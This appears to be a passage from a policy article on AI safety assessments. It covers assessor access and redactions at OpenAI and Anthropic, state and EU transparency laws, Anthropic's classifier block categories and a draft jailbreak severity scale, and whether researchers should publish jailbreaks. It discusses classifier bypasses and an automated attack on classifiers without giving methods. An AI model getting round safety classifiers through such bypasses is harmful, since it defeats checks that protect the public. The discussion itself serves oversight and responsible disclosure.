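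*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for software flaws. It makes less sense for a finding such as "the company's tests miss most deception", because that doesn't help an attacker much.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. Many AI safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme falls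 far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors.

### How much do the redactions hide?

Some redactions have done little harm. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it found five redactions, four labelled by Anthropic as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that disclosing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and given the public little more information about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the redactions it notes, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

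The redactions mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than its October announcement described. Its stated reason was that the details might help other AI developers move faster.

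That may be a good reason, since helping rivals build dangerous models faster could also be a safety problem. But a company would also want secrecy for purely commercial reasons, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see, some of which METR found hard to interpret.

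The law gives developers similar discretion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed redactions for similar reasons but gave state officials access to the full text on request. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

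Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI need to publish summaries only where the risks make it necessary. They can leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office gets the fuller documents, so it can check whether a company has used security as an excuse to hide something embarrassing, but members of the public who see only the summary can't.

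### Rating a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published more about the hacking classifiers at the centre of the dispute. It listed what they should and shouldn't block:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
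| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Attackers could learn most of this by trying requests, so publishing it gives them little. But it lets security professionals whose work falls into the high-risk category see why Fable 5 refuses to help them, and they can then argue that Anthropic should define that category differently.

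Anthropic also proposed a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), where each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor scores four things and adds them up:

$$S = G + B + W + D$$

$G$ is the capability gain, or how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. $B$ is breadth, the range of tasks the jailbreak works on. $W$ is ease of weaponisation, which is higher when turning the jailbreak into a working attack takes less effort and skill. $D$ is discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. If $G$ is zero, the rating is zero whatever the others are. An assessor can raise the final level but not lower it.

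Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, to illustrate the capability gain. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure harm, though it also suits Anthropic. Other models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably have received a low rating.

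The discoverability score is harder to defend. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero, and so does one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, even though the second may still be easy for others to find. If 100 people look for a jailbreak and each has a 0.1% chance of finding it in a given month, the chance that at least one of them finds it that month is about 10%. If each has a 2% chance, the figure is 87%, and the first finder's silence doesn't reduce it. Hall and colleagues point out that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack that somebody found.

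Counting confidentiality in a jailbreak's rating also gives the developer a reason to discourage people who report jailbreaks from publishing, since publication raises the rating. Confidentiality can still help in deciding what to fix first, because a jailbreak that thousands of people already use is more urgent than one that a single researcher has reported. CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws, rates a flaw's basic severity separately from whether attackers have working exploits. Anthropic could likewise score how hard a jailbreak was to find and report separately who knows about it.

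### Should people publish jailbreaks?

Publishing a jailbreak puts pressure on the developer to fix it. It also warns other companies, whose models may have the same weakness, and lets outsiders check whether the fix works. Without published attacks, researchers would have struggled much more to show that so many defences failed. If one researcher found a jailbreak in a few hours, a criminal group or a foreign government may already have it.

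However, publication most helps amateurs who couldn't have found the jailbreak themselves. They may be able to use it for months if the developer can't fix the general weakness soon, and they can use it indefinitely on models with published weights.

The risk also depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. If it only gets a model to find software flaws that other models already find, publishing it does little harm. But it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify posting a working jailbreak that produces reliable instructions for a biological weapon.

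Researchers can disclose a weakness without publishing everything about it. The UK institute did this with its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Customers and governments learned that the attack worked and how little the queries cost, but attackers did not get the full method.

Researchers could generally publish that much after a fixed period, whether or not the developer has fixed the problem, and hold back the working text for as long as it remains dangerous. Without a fixed deadline, a developer could delay publication until it has a complete fix, and may never have to admit that there isn't one. Someone outside the company also needs to be able to check the fix, which the UK institute could not do for the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.
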